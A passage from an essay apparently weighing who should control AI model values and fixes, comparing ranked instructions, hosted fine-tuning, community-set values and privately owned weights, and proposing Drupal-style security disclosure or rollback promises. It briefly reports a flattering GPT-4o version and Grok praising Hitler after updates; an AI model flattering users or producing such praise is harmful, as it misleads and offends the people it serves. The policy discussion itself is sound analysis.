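| Ranked instructions | Good, unless the business using the model objects | Rare, but reaches everyone | Fast | High |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Good if the customer is the user | Common, but testable | Fast to switch off, slower to repair | High |
| Community-set values | Good on shared questions, fair on personal ones | Depends on who trains it | Depends on who runs it | Lower if the community holds the weights |
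| Private ownership of weights | Best if the owner is the user | Common, often unnoticed | Impossible to enforce | Low after download |

"Low after download" needs a qualification, because whoever trained the original model may already have captured it. Tamper-resistant weights, if anyone could make them work, would worsen this problem by preventing owners from changing the developer's choices.

The last two columns are closely connected because the control that lets a provider correct faults also lets it impose values. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it controlled every copy, and the same control would let it give every copy a political slant. Users may also disagree with a provider about what counts as a fault, just as many people would disagree with the Chinese government, which considers an answer about Tiananmen Square to be one.

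Drupal's practice separates the two powers to some extent. When someone privately reports a security flaw, the project's security team keeps it secret while preparing a fix, then publishes the fix and advises site owners to upgrade. Owners can refuse, so the team can't impose changes, but sites stay vulnerable if their owners neglect to upgrade. Model developers could do the same for open weights, but it would work less well because owners who have fine-tuned a model would often have to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired version and test it again.

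A hosting company could also give up part of its power by promising to make no change without notice except restoring an earlier version. That would have fixed GPT-4o's flattery, and probably Grok's praise of Hitler, because a recent update had caused both problems. It would not fix a fault that was in the model from the start.
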